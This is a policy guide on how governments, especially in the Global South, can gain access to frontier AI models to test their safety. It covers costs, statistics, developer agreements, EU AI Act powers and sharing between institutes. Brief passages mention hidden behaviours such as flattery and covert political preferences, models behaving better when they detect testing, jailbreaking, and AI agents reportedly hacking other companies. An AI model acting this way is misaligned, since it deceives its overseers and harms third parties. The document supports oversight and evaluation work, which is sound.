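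Testing for hidden behaviour needs the deepest access. Ordinary chat will expose some of it, and Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator reliably caught flattery and self-promotion that way. But a government may be more worried about a quiet preference for one political party or foreign power, which might appear only in particular conversations. To test for this, a team should first ask for the raw chain of thought, prefilling and raw text completion, then for fine-tuning, and for activations only if someone on the staff knows how to use them. Without that access, the team can report only that it saw nothing suspicious in the conversations it tried. The test should come before release if possible, and certainly before a ministry builds services on the model.

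Few small teams should start here. Those that want to learn can practise without anyone's permission, because Sheshadri and colleagues released their trained models, as did Taylor and colleagues.

### A budget for 22,500 answers

A simple language test shows where the money and time go. The model prices in this example are real, and the other quantities are invented. A team writes 500 prompts, prepares each in five languages, and sends every version to three models three times, producing 22,500 answers.

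If a native speaker takes two minutes to read and score each answer, scoring takes 750 hours. One person scoring for 30 hours a week would need 25 weeks, but one person rarely speaks all five languages, so the team needs five people for five weeks each. Having a second person score every answer would double the hours. If the prompts start in one of the five languages, the team also has to make 2,000 translations, which at six minutes each takes another 200 hours.

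Using the models is cheap by comparison. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If all three models charged that price, and each prompt took 300 tokens and each answer 1,000, the whole test would cost about $954. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives median prices of $2 and $10 for comparable models, which would reduce the total to about $240.

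The bill for using the models could be higher. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that low-resource languages cost more per useful output, and they note the risk of paying in dollars from a budget in a weaker currency. If every prompt and answer used three times as many tokens, the higher estimate would rise to about $2,860. If the models instead reasoned at length and used 10,000 output tokens per answer, it would be about $9,050, even without tripling the tokens. Scorers paid $10 an hour would cost $7,500, so either the models or the scorers could be the larger expense.

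Skilled human judgement is the scarce resource for this kind of test. A team can buy 22 million tokens in an afternoon, but hiring five people who each know one of the languages and can tell a dangerous medical answer from a clumsy one takes longer. An automated judge would save hours, but people would still have to check its work because such judges are unreliable.

Agent tests can be expensive. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting costs an average of $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, according to the company. A fraud test might cost more or less, but at that rate, running 500 tasks once on one model would cost about $13,270. It would be sensible to try 20 tasks before committing to the rest.

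Even 500 prompts leave some uncertainty. If a model fails on 10 per cent of 500 independent prompts, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.026

The true rate for prompts of that kind is therefore probably between 7.4 and 12.6 per cent. Suppose the model then fails on 12 per cent of another 500 prompts in a second language. The margin on the difference between the two languages is about 3.9 points, so a gap of two points could easily be chance. (If the prompts are translations of one another, comparing them in pairs may narrow it.)

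Repeating a prompt adds less information than using a new one. Three repeats show whether the model's answer is stable, but they don't turn 500 prompts into 1,500 independent ones. Similarly, 500 rewordings of the same request don't count as 500 independent prompts. A team short of scorers could run each prompt once on two models. It would then have 5,000 answers to score, which would take about 167 hours, and the margin of error for each model in each language would still be no more than about 2.6 percentage points at a 10 per cent failure rate.

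### Common errors

Asking for more access than a test needs can delay approval, because each extra item gives the developer's security team another risk to assess. Some teams do this, perhaps because they expect the developer to bargain them down. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) matches six types of access against seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the test is over. Google supported the project, and people from frontier developers joined the workshops behind it, so it is a fair guide to what developers worry about, although it leaves out access by government regulators. If a team testing Kiswahili health advice asks for activations it doesn't need, the request may hold up access that the developer would have approved in a week.

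Asking for access without the staff to use it is just as wasteful. One person working eight hours a day has 160 hours in 20 business days, so 750 hours of scoring would occupy nearly five people for the whole period, leaving them no time to design anything. The team should prepare the prompts, translations and scoring rules, and hire the scorers, before access begins. Taylor and colleagues' testers prepared most of their methods in advance and still found 240 hours too few to sort five models correctly.

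The most harmful error is to treat a pass on a limited test as proof of safety. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 500 independent prompts. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 harmful answers per million similar requests. That limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and doesn't cover an attacker's carefully chosen wording, an agent with tools, or a model that behaves better because it detects that it is being tested.

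Casper and colleagues concluded that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing the auditors' access and methods. A minister can rely on a result such as "no harmful answers to 500 prompts in Kiswahili, through the public interface, with safeguards on, in November 2026", but a team that reports "the model is safe in Kiswahili" is claiming far more than it found.

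## Asking the developer directly

A team that knows which access it needs can write directly to the developer, as the British and American institutes did. If the developer agrees, the team may get free use of the public product, regular talks with the developer's safety staff, or access to a model before its release. Companies use the word "partnership" for all three, so anyone judging an agreement has to read its terms.

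### Australia and Rwanda

On 1 April 2026, Australia's science minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum of understanding. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) promised to share its findings on models' emerging capabilities and risks with Australia's AI Safety Institute, and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. Neither promise is in the memorandum itself. Clause 2.1 of the version that the Australian Government (2026) published covers only "technical exchanges and collaborations" with the institute and similar bodies, to build a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks.

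Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda, also from early 2026, is about using Claude in health, education and software development in government. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes the same three areas as Anthropic's own announcement. Neither mentions a role for Rwanda in evaluating models.

| | Australia: signed text | Australia: Anthropic's announcement | Rwanda: both sides' announcements |
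|---|---|---|---|
| Work with a safety institute | Technical exchanges and collaborations | Central to the agreement | Not mentioned |
| Findings on model risks | Shared understanding only | Anthropic will share them | Not mentioned |
| Joint evaluations | Not mentioned | Anthropic will take part | Not mentioned |
| Access before release | Not mentioned | Mentioned for the US, UK and Japan | Not mentioned |
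| Use by government | The parties will explore it | Not mentioned | Claude tools and training for public-sector developers |
| Credits | Not mentioned | AUD$3 million for four research institutions | Some for government developers, amount not given |
| Duration | Not given | Not given | Three years |
| Legal effect | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The entry on access before release is ambiguous. Anthropic wrote that the Australian agreement "mirrors" its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, and that early access had helped those governments. Anthropic did not promise Australia early access, though a reader could easily infer it from these statements.

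The Australian memorandum is a statement of intent with no legal effect, and it commits neither side to any later arrangement. It is unclear from the two announcements whether the Rwandan memorandum is binding. Many memoranda of understanding are not, but that depends on their wording.

Australian officials seem to have expected the details on safety to come later. In a ministerial brief that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law, they compared the memorandum to a "head agreement", a broad agreement whose details the parties fill in later. They wrote that departments would "possibly" negotiate more detailed work with Anthropic, for instance on AI safety. In March, a senior official had circulated a draft confidentiality deed with the draft memorandum, which suggests that the two sides planned to exchange information they couldn't publish.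 The terms of the joint evaluations may therefore be in a separate document, or nobody may have written them down yet.

In the same brief, Australia's aims for the meeting with Amodei were investment that served the national interest, recognition of the signing, and attention to AI's effects on the economy and society. Model access was not among them, although officials did name safety as one of the areas where they wanted to turn intent into action. A safety team whose ministry is negotiating with a developer should get testing included in the ministry's aims early. The first meeting in Australia's brief took place in August 2025, more than seven months before the signing.

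Rwanda could still build on its memorandum with Anthropic. Suppose its health ministry wants to use Claude to answer questions in Kinyarwanda about malaria in pregnancy. It could ask Anthropic for a short supplement that gives a local team one fixed version of the model, permission to send prompts about dangerous doses, complete logs and the right to publish. Anthropic would have a reason to agree, since it has committed to helping Rwanda reduce malaria and maternal deaths, and bad advice would work against both goals. Government developers could run the first few hundred prompts on the credits they already have, if the terms allow it.

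### Agreements with other developers

Most of the deals that American developers announced around the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 were also about using AI. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the summit, lists $30 million from Google for a challenge to bring AI into government and a climate technology centre that Google launched with India's Principal Scientific Adviser. OpenAI planned to work with Indian institutes to train 100,000 developers and students. Microsoft's *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026) describes a $50 billion programme of investment across the Global South by the end of the decade, which includes strengthening multilingual AI. None of these descriptions includes a right for a public body to test a model.

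One Indian partnership does involve testing. Anthropic is working with Karya, an Indian organisation that gathers language data, and the Collective Intelligence Project to build evaluations of how well its models handle local tasks in farming and law. Experts from the Indian nonprofits Digital Green and Adalat AI are helping. Anthropic intends to publish the evaluations, according to BestMediaInfo, so a government team could then run them itself. But the work is meant to improve Anthropic's models, and testing whether Claude gives a farmer good advice in Marathi doesn't show whether someone could persuade it to help with fraud in that language.

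Chinese developers have released the weights of many of their models, including Alibaba's Qwen family, so a team can test those without an agreement. Closed Chinese models present the same access problem as closed American ones. No Global South government appears to have a public agreement to test a closed Chinese model before release.

### The New Delhi commitments

Many developers also made a joint promise at the summit, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February 2026. The Asia Group names seven foreign signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian ones (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). None of these companies is Chinese.

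The companies made two commitments. They will publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, and they will strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures, especially in the Global South. Some summaries list four commitments because the minister, after introducing two, read out the second in three slightly different versions, as the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the language commitment includes working together on flexible tools and benchmarks for under-represented languages.

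Both commitments are voluntary. The Asia Group says the usage statistics are due by the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027, but gives no deadline for the language evaluations. It expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, which is also voluntary. The published accounts mention no minimum number of languages and no right for government institutes to take part. A company could probably meet the language commitment by testing its own model in a few more languages and publishing a paragraph about it.

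Reactions were mixed. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the computer scientist Stuart Russell saw any commitments at all as a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) called the language commitment a "massive step forward" but warned that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results periodically and to tell the communities they consulted what changed.

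Since then, the signatories have done little in public that clearly follows from the language commitment. Anthropic announced its work with Karya shortly before the summit's announcement, and Microsoft's programme came two days before the commitments, so neither is evidence of what the language commitment added. The clearest follow-up is *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

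The brief cites the New Delhi commitments and sensibly recommends that testers report each language separately and check automated judges in every language before relying on them. It also describes AI safety institutes as "natural partners" for developing evaluations in their countries' languages. However, it contains no test results for the signatories' models and no offer of access.

The commitments are still useful in a letter. A team in Bangladesh or Senegal can point out that the company has promised to strengthen testing in languages like theirs, offer to do some of that testing, and suggest that the company include the work in its next Hiroshima report. If the company declines, it has to find another way to keep its promise.

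### Credits and researcher programmes

A university group is more likely to get free credits than a signed agreement. Credits cover use of a model through its API, the interface that lets a program send it prompts. They reduce the cost of testing, but the group normally gets the same product as any other customer.

In 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in credits, which expired after 12 months and were available only in countries where OpenAI sold API access. Anthropic had a similar programme for research on AI safety and alignment. Its usage policy then banned jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) without its authorisation, while OpenAI's policy made an exception for research that followed its publication rules. These terms change often, so a team should check the current ones. It should also get written permission before sending harmful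 prompts, because approval for credits may not include it.

At Fable 5.2's prices, $1,000 would just cover model usage for the 22,500-answer language test costed earlier. It would not be enough if the models reasoned at length, and it would not cover the scorers' pay. A 12-month limit also matters, because a team that applies before translating its prompts may lose months of access to the credit while it hires translators.

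Other credits are restricted to particular purposes. The AUD$3 million that Anthropic announced in Australia went to four institutions for medical research and computing education. A separate scheme offers up to US$50,000 to venture-backed start-ups in fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling. A national evaluation team would not qualify for either.

Three benchmarks for African languages show what researchers can do with this kind of access. IrokoBench tests reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge in 17 languages. AfroBench covers 15 kinds of task and 64 languages. Uhura tests science knowledge and truthfulness in six languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Zulu. On all three, models did worse in African languages than in English. The researchers needed only the models' answers to show this, so credits can pay for the model use in such work, and anyone can repeat it when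 a new model comes out.

But credits would not have taken these projects much further, since credits don't buy early access to a model or a version without safeguards. Only Uhura's truthfulness questions come close to a safety test. Human translators produced Uhura and IrokoBench from existing English tests, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that translated tests can drift in meaning and miss harms that have no English counterpart. Someone has to write questions about those harms from scratch, and teams can't use API credits to pay for that work.

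Bhatia and colleagues also object to researcher programmes because the company picks its own evaluators. They want companies to adopt safe harbours, which are promises not to take legal action against people who test models in good faith. For a small team, this could be worth more than $1,000 in credits, because the team would lose weeks of work if it lost its account in the middle of a test.

### What a team can offer

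Many teams will begin by offering language expertise, but a developer can also get this elsewhere, as Anthropic did through Karya. Microsoft has also worked with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes the result, a community-driven evaluation in 11 languages. Community health workers helped to build it, and Bhatia and colleagues report that the workers told the developers which words patients use and how long an answer should be.

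A government team therefore needs to offer something a contractor can't. It may know which frauds the police are seeing this month, how a national payment system works, or which clinics will use a chatbot next year. It may also have a minister who has agreed to act on the result. The Frontier Model Forum thinks that, for sensitive tests, safety institutes are well placed to bring together experts who are native speakers and provide secure facilities.

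A team can also use the Forum's brief to argue for testing in its own language. There are more than 7,000 languages, too many to test in depth, so the brief suggests tiers, with the fullest testing for languages chosen partly by number of speakers and the presence of people who might misuse a model. A Bengali team can make its case on the number of speakers alone. A team working in a smaller language could cite the brief's point that attackers can exploit any language, however few people normally use it with a chatbot.

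A team can also cite the brief when asking to run prompts with the filters on and then off. The Forum says that multilingual testers need to examine the model and the product separately, so the team can quote the industry's own reasoning.

A large market helps, but it mostly gets a developer to improve its product. By February 2026, India was Anthropic's second-largest market, as Nolan reported. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and collected better training data in ten Indian languages, yet three months later the government was still negotiating for access to Mythos. Smaller countries could negotiate together, particularly if they share a language, but someone would have to organise it. Australia's officials planned to offer Amodei renewable energy, land and talent. A safety team can't promise these on its own, but its government sometimes can.

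An unknown team's best opening is probably a small, careful finding about the developer's public product. Suppose the team sends 50 varied prompts in Kiswahili and gets ten dangerous answers. The failure rate is 20 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true rate is uncertain but the problem is obviously real. The team can send the developer the prompts, the answers and a note on how it scored them, then ask for the access it needs to find the cause. This shows that the team can do the work and gives the developer something useful before the developer has agreed to anything.

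### Why a developer may still decline

Some tests create legal and security problems. The Frontier Model Forum notes that American export controls may apply to the prompts and technical material used in CBRN and advanced cyber tests, which would limit who in another country can see them. Translators, translation software and annotation platforms can all leak dangerous details, and each added language means more people to vet. The central bank's request for a restricted model with its cyber filters off raises most of these problems. A test of health advice in Kinyarwanda raises few of them, so a team without a track record should start with a request like that.

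The developer may also doubt that the team is a suitable partner. Anthropic's Australian announcement named the safety institutes of four governments, all of which are rich and belong to the Network. Amodei said that Australia's investment in AI safety made it a natural partner. A government that has only announced an institute will find it harder to show that kind of investment, and it may not have a body that can sign a confidentiality agreement.

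Developers also have less flattering reasons to refuse. Outside testing takes staff away from a launch and may produce an embarrassing public result. Agreeing to one government's request also makes it harder to turn down the many others that could ask. Developers rarely have to give any of these reasons, because in most countries no law requires them to answer the letter.

A team can make refusal less likely by splitting its request. It might first ask for written permission to send harmful prompts to the public product, which takes the developer almost no effort. It could then ask for a fixed model version and logs, and finally for the developer to remove the filters. If the developer refuses the second request, the team still has permission to run its language test.

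## Working through a regulator or a partner institute

A team that can't get access from a developer can ask for help from a body that already has it, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, the American CAISI or the EU's AI Office. That body can share its own findings, run the team's tests, host some of the team's staff, or persuade the developer to let it share its access. It often needs the developer's permission to help in any of these ways.

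### Four ways a host can help

| What the host does | Who must agree | What the partner sees | What the partner can't check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares its findings | The host, and the developer if the findings include confidential details | The results the host passes on | Whether the host left anything out | Documented |
| Runs the partner's tests | The host, and probably the developer | Scores, or full answers if the host returns them | Whether the host used the version and settings it reported | Documented in one of the Network's joint tests |
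| Takes in the partner's staff | The host, the partner and probably the developer | Whatever the host shows the visitor | Anything the visitor may not repeat at home | Best treated as a proposal |
| Shares its access | The developer, the host and possibly the host's government | The model's answers, first hand | Whatever that level of access hides | Best treated as a proposal |

Sharing findings takes the least work, and institutes already do it. Britain's institute found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 per cent of the time, a result the Brussels think tank CEPS cites in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). A central bank in Dhaka can use that figure without asking anyone. But the figure doesn't show how many attempts the model had, which tools it used or how close it came on the tasks it failed. The bank could send those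 questions to the institute, which may find answering them much easier than arranging access to the model.

When a host runs the partner's tests, the partner writes the prompts and scoring rules, the host puts the prompts to the model, and native speakers in the partner's country score the answers. Kenya and Singapore divided the work roughly this way in one of the Network's joint tests, although Singapore was running the test for every participant. The partner should ask for the full answers, since a host's staff in London are unlikely to be able to judge medical advice in Kiswahili. It can also partly check the host's work by adding 20 prompts that both sides run on a public model. If the two sets of answers differ widely, the host may have used different settings.

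The central bank has a harder problem, because its test needs a copy of the national payment system. Sending that copy abroad could reveal the system's weaknesses to a foreign government, and to the developer if it keeps logs. The bank could instead send a mock-up built from the same kinds of software, in which its own engineers have planted some flaws. The test would be less realistic, but the bank would know which flaws the model should find.

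Hosting a partner's staff could teach the partner more than a report would. A tester from Nairobi might spend three months with the British team, learn how it sets up a cyber test and help to write one in Kiswahili. The tester would probably have to pass a security check and sign a confidentiality agreement, so the home team might get back a better-trained colleague but no results. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, asked richer countries to help set up safety institutes in the Global South, beginning with a feasibility study within six months. Staff placements would be a fairly cheap way to start giving that help.

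Shared access would help the central bank most. Its testers would log in to the host's secure platform, watch the model work and change the test when something unexpected happened. However, the developer would have to rely on the host's assurances about a team it may never have met. The host's government may have to agree as well, because export controls can restrict which foreigners may use a model.

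### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Office is an unusual host because the law gives it a right to information and access. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission, which contains the Office, can require a developer to hand over the documents it must keep under the Act and any other information needed to check its compliance. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful general-purpose models, got extra questions.

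*Article 92* lets the Office evaluate a model itself, either to check whether the developer is complying when the information from Article 91 isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Office first consults a board of representatives from the member states, and may talk to the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then sends a request that gives its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. Those fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

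The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed rules, took effect on 10 August. It allows the Commission to ask for access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can ask for all the access the developer's own employees have, which is more than Charnock and colleagues include in their highest access level. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

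The Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, and lawyers were contesting how far the Act reached (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews).

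The law firm CMS raised a similar doubt in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. The Act covers models placed on the EU market and systems whose output is used in the EU. CMS thought it unclear whether it also covers a model that the developer blocks in Europe but someone elsewhere uses to hack European systems. If it doesn't, the Office may have the least power over the restricted models that governments most want to test.

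A foreign government can't directly use the Office's powers. Kenya's health ministry, for example, can't commission an Article 92 evaluation of medical advice in Kiswahili, because the quality of that advice is not a compliance question and does not, on its own, pose a systemic risk to the EU. A safeguard against cyberattacks that fails in Kiswahili could pose such a risk, because an attacker in Europe can also write requests in Kiswahili.

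The team that found such a failure could take it to the Act's scientific panel of outside experts, which can send the Office a formal alert if a simple majority of its members agree. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also lets the panel hold hearings to gather evidence from interested parties, and three members are enough to ask the chair for one. The members' names are public, so the team could send them its prompts, the model's answers and a note on why the failure matters in Europe. An alert could lead to an evaluation, but the team wouldn't control the test and might never see the full results.

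### What the EU can share, and with whom

The Office can share non-confidential findings with anyone. Article 78 of the EU AI Act covers confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. The Commission and member states may exchange this information with "regulatory authorities" in non-EU countries, but only where necessary and only if those countries have signed a confidentiality arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection.

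That wording is a problem for most safety institutes because they don't regulate anything. Kenya's institute might not qualify even if Kenya signed an arrangement, and India's doesn't formally exist yet. A country may therefore need its data protection authority or communications regulator to sign the arrangement and receive the information. The country should also settle whether that regulator may pass the information to the safety team. Otherwise, the evaluation results could end up with people who can't interpret them. A suitable arrangement would make sharing lawful, but the EU could still refuse any particular request.

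Authorities that collect data under the Act must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose, so a partner that waits a year to ask for the details of an evaluation may find that the authority has deleted them.

Non-EU experts can take part in the EU's work directly by joining its scientific panel. The panel has at most 60 members, and at least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which leaves up to 12 places for everyone else. The European Commission's published list has 60 members, 11 of them from other countries. These include two each from Britain, Canada and the United States, but only one from Africa, Sahar Abdelnabi of Egypt. Members serve renewable two-year terms, so a Global South expert who wants to join will probably have to wait for a vacancy or the next round of appointments.

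The Commission can also appoint experts from outside the panel to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call and keep a standing list. The selection rules set no nationality condition, though a particular call might add one. The Commission checks the experts' independence, including any contracts with developers during at least the previous 12 months. An agreement that gives a team access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's models could therefore count against its staff when they apply to the Commission.

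Experts from either group must keep what they learn confidential, and panel members serve in a personal capacity. A Kenyan researcher who spent a month examining a model's weights for the Commission couldn't tell Kenya's government what she found, though her country would still gain from her experience.

### Goodwill and legal power

Britain's institute has no comparable power, so it depends on developers' goodwill. Some people think this helps, because developers may show more to a voluntary partner that only tests and advises than to a regulator that could fine them over what they disclose.

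The early history of Mythos Preview supports this view. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the British institute had already tested the model when the AI Office still wouldn't say whether it had access. Germany's federal cybersecurity office had learned something about how Mythos worked from talking to Anthropic, but couldn't test it. Anthropic also declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

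A regulator doesn't need the developer to be willing. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as promising that the Commission would get access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August. OpenAI offered the Commission one of its models before then, but the stated aim was to help protect European institutions and utilities, which is closer to using a model than evaluating it. In September, ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 after negotiations and began testing it, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

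Developers' goodwill also proved less dependable than it had looked in the spring. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a newer model that the British institute reportedly didn't get before launch.

These cases don't prove that regulation makes developers either less or more willing to cooperate. Britain had been working with Anthropic since 2023 and had one of the strongest testing teams in the world, which could be enough to explain its early access. ENISA got Mythos 5 about five weeks after the AI Office's powers began, but ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, and the talks had started earlier. The argument that regulation helps is still the stronger one for models on sale in Europe, because the Commission can now fine a developer that refuses. For unreleased models, and for those that developers keep out of Europe, it is far from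 clear that the law gets the Commission more access than Britain got through goodwill.

A partner in the Global South faces a different obstacle with each host. The British institute can share whatever its agreements with developers allow, but if it shares too much, it may not get access to the next model. The AI Office has less reason to worry about losing access, but it has to follow the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU AI Act.

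### What Britain and the United States might share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the two institutes with the best access should give the rest of the Network. It suggests asking two questions about each kind of information: whether it includes a company's sensitive secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or threaten national security. The institutes would share the information if both answers are no, withhold it if either is yes, and otherwise decide case by case.

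| Information | Proposal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons on running an institute, and research plans | Share | Others can grow faster and avoid repeating work |
| Standards for evaluations | Share | Institutes need a common view of what to test and how |
| Standards for managing risk | Share | Governments can agree on the evidence even if they set different limits |
| Testing software, such as Britain's Inspect | Share | Others can contribute sooner |
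| Definitions of an AI incident | Share | A future international reporting system would need them |
| Early results of safety and evaluation research | Case by case | They could help developers build more capable models |
| Results of pre-release tests, after the model's release | Case by case | Detailed results could strain relations with the developer |
| Results of post-release tests | Case by case | The same |
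| Risk estimates and forecasts of capabilities | Case by case | They could tempt a criminal to seek unauthorised access to a model |
| Detailed evaluation methods | Case by case | They could show attackers how to draw out dangerous abilities |
| Reports of cyber incidents at developers | Withhold | They could expose weaknesses and help someone steal a model |
| Results of pre-release tests, before the model's release | Withhold | Commercial or geopolitical rivals could benefit from a leak |
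| Access to unreleased models | Withhold | The same |
| Weights, private datasets and technical secrets | Withhold | The same |

This is one researcher's tentative proposal, and it starts from British and American interests. Given those interests, most of the reasons for withholding are sensible. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a developer whose secrets reach ten governments may stop sharing them with the UK. But the proposal would leave the other members with a lot of advice about testing and very little to test. Inspect, one of the things it offers, is open-source software, so a country outside the Network can already use it.

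Under the proposal, the two institutes could still share withheld information bilaterally with trusted allies. This seems likely to favour governments that already have close security ties to Britain or the United States, although a well-prepared team could try to earn the same trust.

Thurnherr also warns of a research "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same results and methods. This is a good reason to let partners run their own tests rather than only sending them reports. If the British team's cyber tests had a blind spot, ten institutes that relied on its findings would share it, while a second team with different tests might notice it.

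She thinks later work should divide her categories more finely, and a team can do this in its request. The failure rate of a public chatbot on 500 Kiswahili health questions reveals no trade secret and wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so a host should have little trouble sharing it. A list of the exact prompts that got past the chatbot's cyber filters would help attackers, so the team should ask for it separately.

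Explaining what the host would gain also helps. Thurnherr points out that institutes with similar methods make fewer conflicting demands on developers, and more partners with early access to research can share the work. A Bengali team could offer to test one of the host's safeguards in Bengali and send back scores from native speakers, whom the host would otherwise have to find and pay.

### Conditions for doing business at home

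A government can set conditions in its own market instead of relying entirely on foreign hosts. It can often do this fastest as a customer. A health ministry that buys a chatbot can require the seller to let a safety team send harmful prompts, keep the version fixed during the test, provide logs and allow publication. A clause in the tender may be enough, without a new law. The ministry has the most influence before it signs, when the seller still wants the contract.

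Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, called procurement "a really important lever" for the Global South in a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). At the same event, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained that companies face no penalty for being unsafe and so don't plan for the cost of safety. A contract can create a penalty, for instance by letting the buyer withhold part of the payment until the product passes an agreed test.

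Procurement can secure access only to systems the government is buying. If the seller is a local firm that builds on GPT or Claude, it may not be able to grant the right to attack the underlying model, so the tender should ask for the developer's written consent. If the ministry's budget is small, the developer may prefer to lose the sale rather than consent.

Regulators can reach products that the government doesn't buy, but the precedents in India, Brazil and Kenya are mostly about other things.

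India came closest to requiring permission for AI models in March 2024, when its IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get government approval before offering under-tested models to the public. Companies objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. The AI governance guidelines that India published in November 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. India could still make testing a condition of sale, but it would probably want a narrower rule, perhaps one limited to models above a set capability level.

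Brazil has shown that a regulator in the Global South can make a large developer change its practices. In July 2024 its data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data and threatened a daily fine. It lifted the order the following month, after Meta agreed to a plan for informing users and letting them object. In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill, with stricter duties for high-risk systems, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. A safety team with ideas about testing should propose them for a bill like this while legislators can still amend it.

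Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 lets the country's data commissioner inspect how organisations handle personal data. The commissioner could use this power to examine a lender that scores borrowers with AI, but the law wasn't designed for testing whether a model can hack into a bank's systems. Kenya was still developing its AI policy in mid-2026, so it has a chance to add a right to test models.

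None of these measures gives a regulator anything like the EU's right to demand a model's weights. A country could copy Article 92, but it would need staff who can use that right, and even the EU has few. A developer might also leave a small country rather than comply. A more modest rule may be more useful, such as requiring any developer that sells in the country to let a public body test its released products without suspending the testers' accounts.

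Rules for the domestic market have the same gap as the EU's. Anthropic wasn't selling Mythos Preview to the Indian public, so a condition of sale wouldn't have given India access to the model. A central bank that needs a restricted model still has to persuade the developer or a host to give it access.

### Pooling staff and requests

Countries that can't afford a full team could share one. For the language test costed earlier, five countries could each provide one native speaker for 150 hours of scoring and receive results for all five languages. They could run the test on public products without waiting for an agreement with a developer.

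Several regional bodies could organise work like this, but they are at very different stages.

The African safety institute that Segun and colleagues proposed, with its multilingual benchmarks, would be the most useful for testing, but it is still a proposal, with no budget, staff or models. The Global Center on AI Governance lists the paper proposing it among its projects, alongside an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. A hub with researchers could start work on the benchmarks before African governments agree on an institute, but only a government or an intergovernmental body could sign an agreement on their behalf.

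Malaysia promoted a regional AI safety network in 2025, while it chaired ASEAN, Southeast Asia's intergovernmental association. Before relying on such a network, a ministry should ask who pays for it, how many testers it employs and whether any developer has agreed to work with it.

A separate project, the Asia AI4D Observatory, has more definite backing, from Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry. It will run for three years from February 2026 across South and Southeast Asia. According to *LIRNEasia leads new Asia Observatory on Responsible AI Innovations for Development* (Perera, 2026), the think tank LIRNEasia and three other organisations will gather evidence, build regional networks and inform policy. They could help a team find colleagues in Dhaka or Jakarta, but they are unlikely to supply a frontier model.

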